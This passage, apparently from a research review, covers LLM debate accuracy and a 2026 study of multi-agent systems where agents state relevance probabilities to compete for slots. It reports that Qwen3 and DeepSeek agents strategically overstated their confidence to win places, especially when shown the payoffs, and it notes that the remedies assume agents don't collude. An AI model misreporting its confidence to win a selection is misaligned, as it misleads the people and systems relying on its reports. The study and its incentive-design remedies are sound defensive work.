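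The study's title overstates its results for models. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o started between 86% and 93% accuracy and hardly changed. With assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Debate most clearly harmed Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges. GPT-4o answered correctly after 78.5% of debates when they gave it the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants, and after 69.8% when they did not.

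### Exaggerating to win a place

The judges in these studies had little to gain by misstating their confidence, but an agent can gain by overstating its confidence when a higher number gets its work chosen. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which several agents offer contributions, state how likely each is to be relevant, and compete for a few places. They show that a proper scoring rule alone can't keep such agents honest.

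Suppose one place is open and a rival has reported 0.70. An agent believes its own contribution has a 0.60 chance of being relevant, and getting the place is worth 0.20 to it. Reporting 0.71 wins the place and worsens the agent's expected Brier score by only 0.11², or 0.012. In general, exaggerating by an amount x pays whenever

b > ηx²

where b is the value of the place and η is the weight on the score. A larger η shrinks the range in which lying pays but never removes it, because the benefit arrives all at once when the agent crosses the cutoff, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny.

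The remedy, audited pivot scoring, changes what the agent receives in four ways:

- It subtracts the value of the place, so being chosen is no longer a prize.
- It credits a chosen agent if its contribution proves relevant.
- It charges the agent for the value that others lose because it took the place.
- It adds a Brier score for the stated probability.

To calculate the credit and the score, someone has to check whether contributions were relevant. Zhou and colleagues check a random sample of contributions, including ones that weren't chosen, and scale up the payments to make up for the contributions they don't check. If they check one in ten, each checked contribution counts ten times.

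In the example, the agent that reports 0.71 now expects a credit of 0.60 but is charged 0.70, because it displaced a rival with a reported 0.70 chance of being relevant. Exaggerating leaves it 0.112 worse off than honesty, including the 0.012 from the Brier score. Compensated proper scoring, a simpler rule that Boutilier proposed in 2011, only subtracts the value of the place and adds the score. It also makes honesty the best choice, but exaggerating would leave the agent only 0.012 worse off, so an agent that miscalculated slightly might still exaggerate.

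Zhou and colleagues tested these rules on 200 web searches, with six agents competing for two places. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one experiment, the agents chose their reports unaided. In another, a tool showed them the expected payoff of each possible report, but they still made the choice.

| Payment rule | Average gap between reported and initial confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
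|---|---|---|
| No incentive, unaided | 0.185 | 0% |
| Value of a place only, unaided | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Value of a place plus Brier score, unaided | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Value of a place plus Brier score, with tool | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Compensated proper scoring, with tool | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring, with tool | 0.014 | 0.8% |

A proper score reduced exaggeration but didn't stop it, and the agents exaggerated more when they could see the payoffs. Both remedies, audited pivot scoring and a simpler rule, nearly eliminated exaggeration. The simpler rule led to the same choice of agents as honest reports would have on 92.5% of searches, compared with 85.5% for audited pivot scoring. But audited pivot scoring did better in simulations where agents calculated their payoffs imprecisely. At one level of error, 11.2% of reports changed who was chosen under audited pivot scoring, compared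 with 18.6% under the simpler rule.

In the first row, the agents' confidence moved by 0.185 on average when they were asked again with nothing at stake, so incentives don't explain the change. Their initial beliefs were also poor, with a Brier score of 0.414, and reporting them honestly doesn't make them more accurate. When the agents discussed their beliefs before reporting, the Brier score improved to 0.198, but the beliefs became less useful for choosing agents. A measure of how well the chosen agents' documents were ranked, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.453 to 0.364. Choosing the best two of six depends on the order of the probabilities, and discussion can make that order worse even when it makes the probabilities more accurate overall.

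Audited pivot scoring also needs an accurate figure for what a place is worth to each agent. When Zhou and colleagues introduced a 5% error into that figure, the system chose the same agents as it would have with honest reports only 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% under the simpler rule. Checking one contribution in ten made payments at least 15 times as variable as checking them all. The theory also assumes that agents don't collude or plan for later rounds. Like the wagers that Luo and colleagues designed, the payments require known answers, which a developer won't have for the hardest questions.
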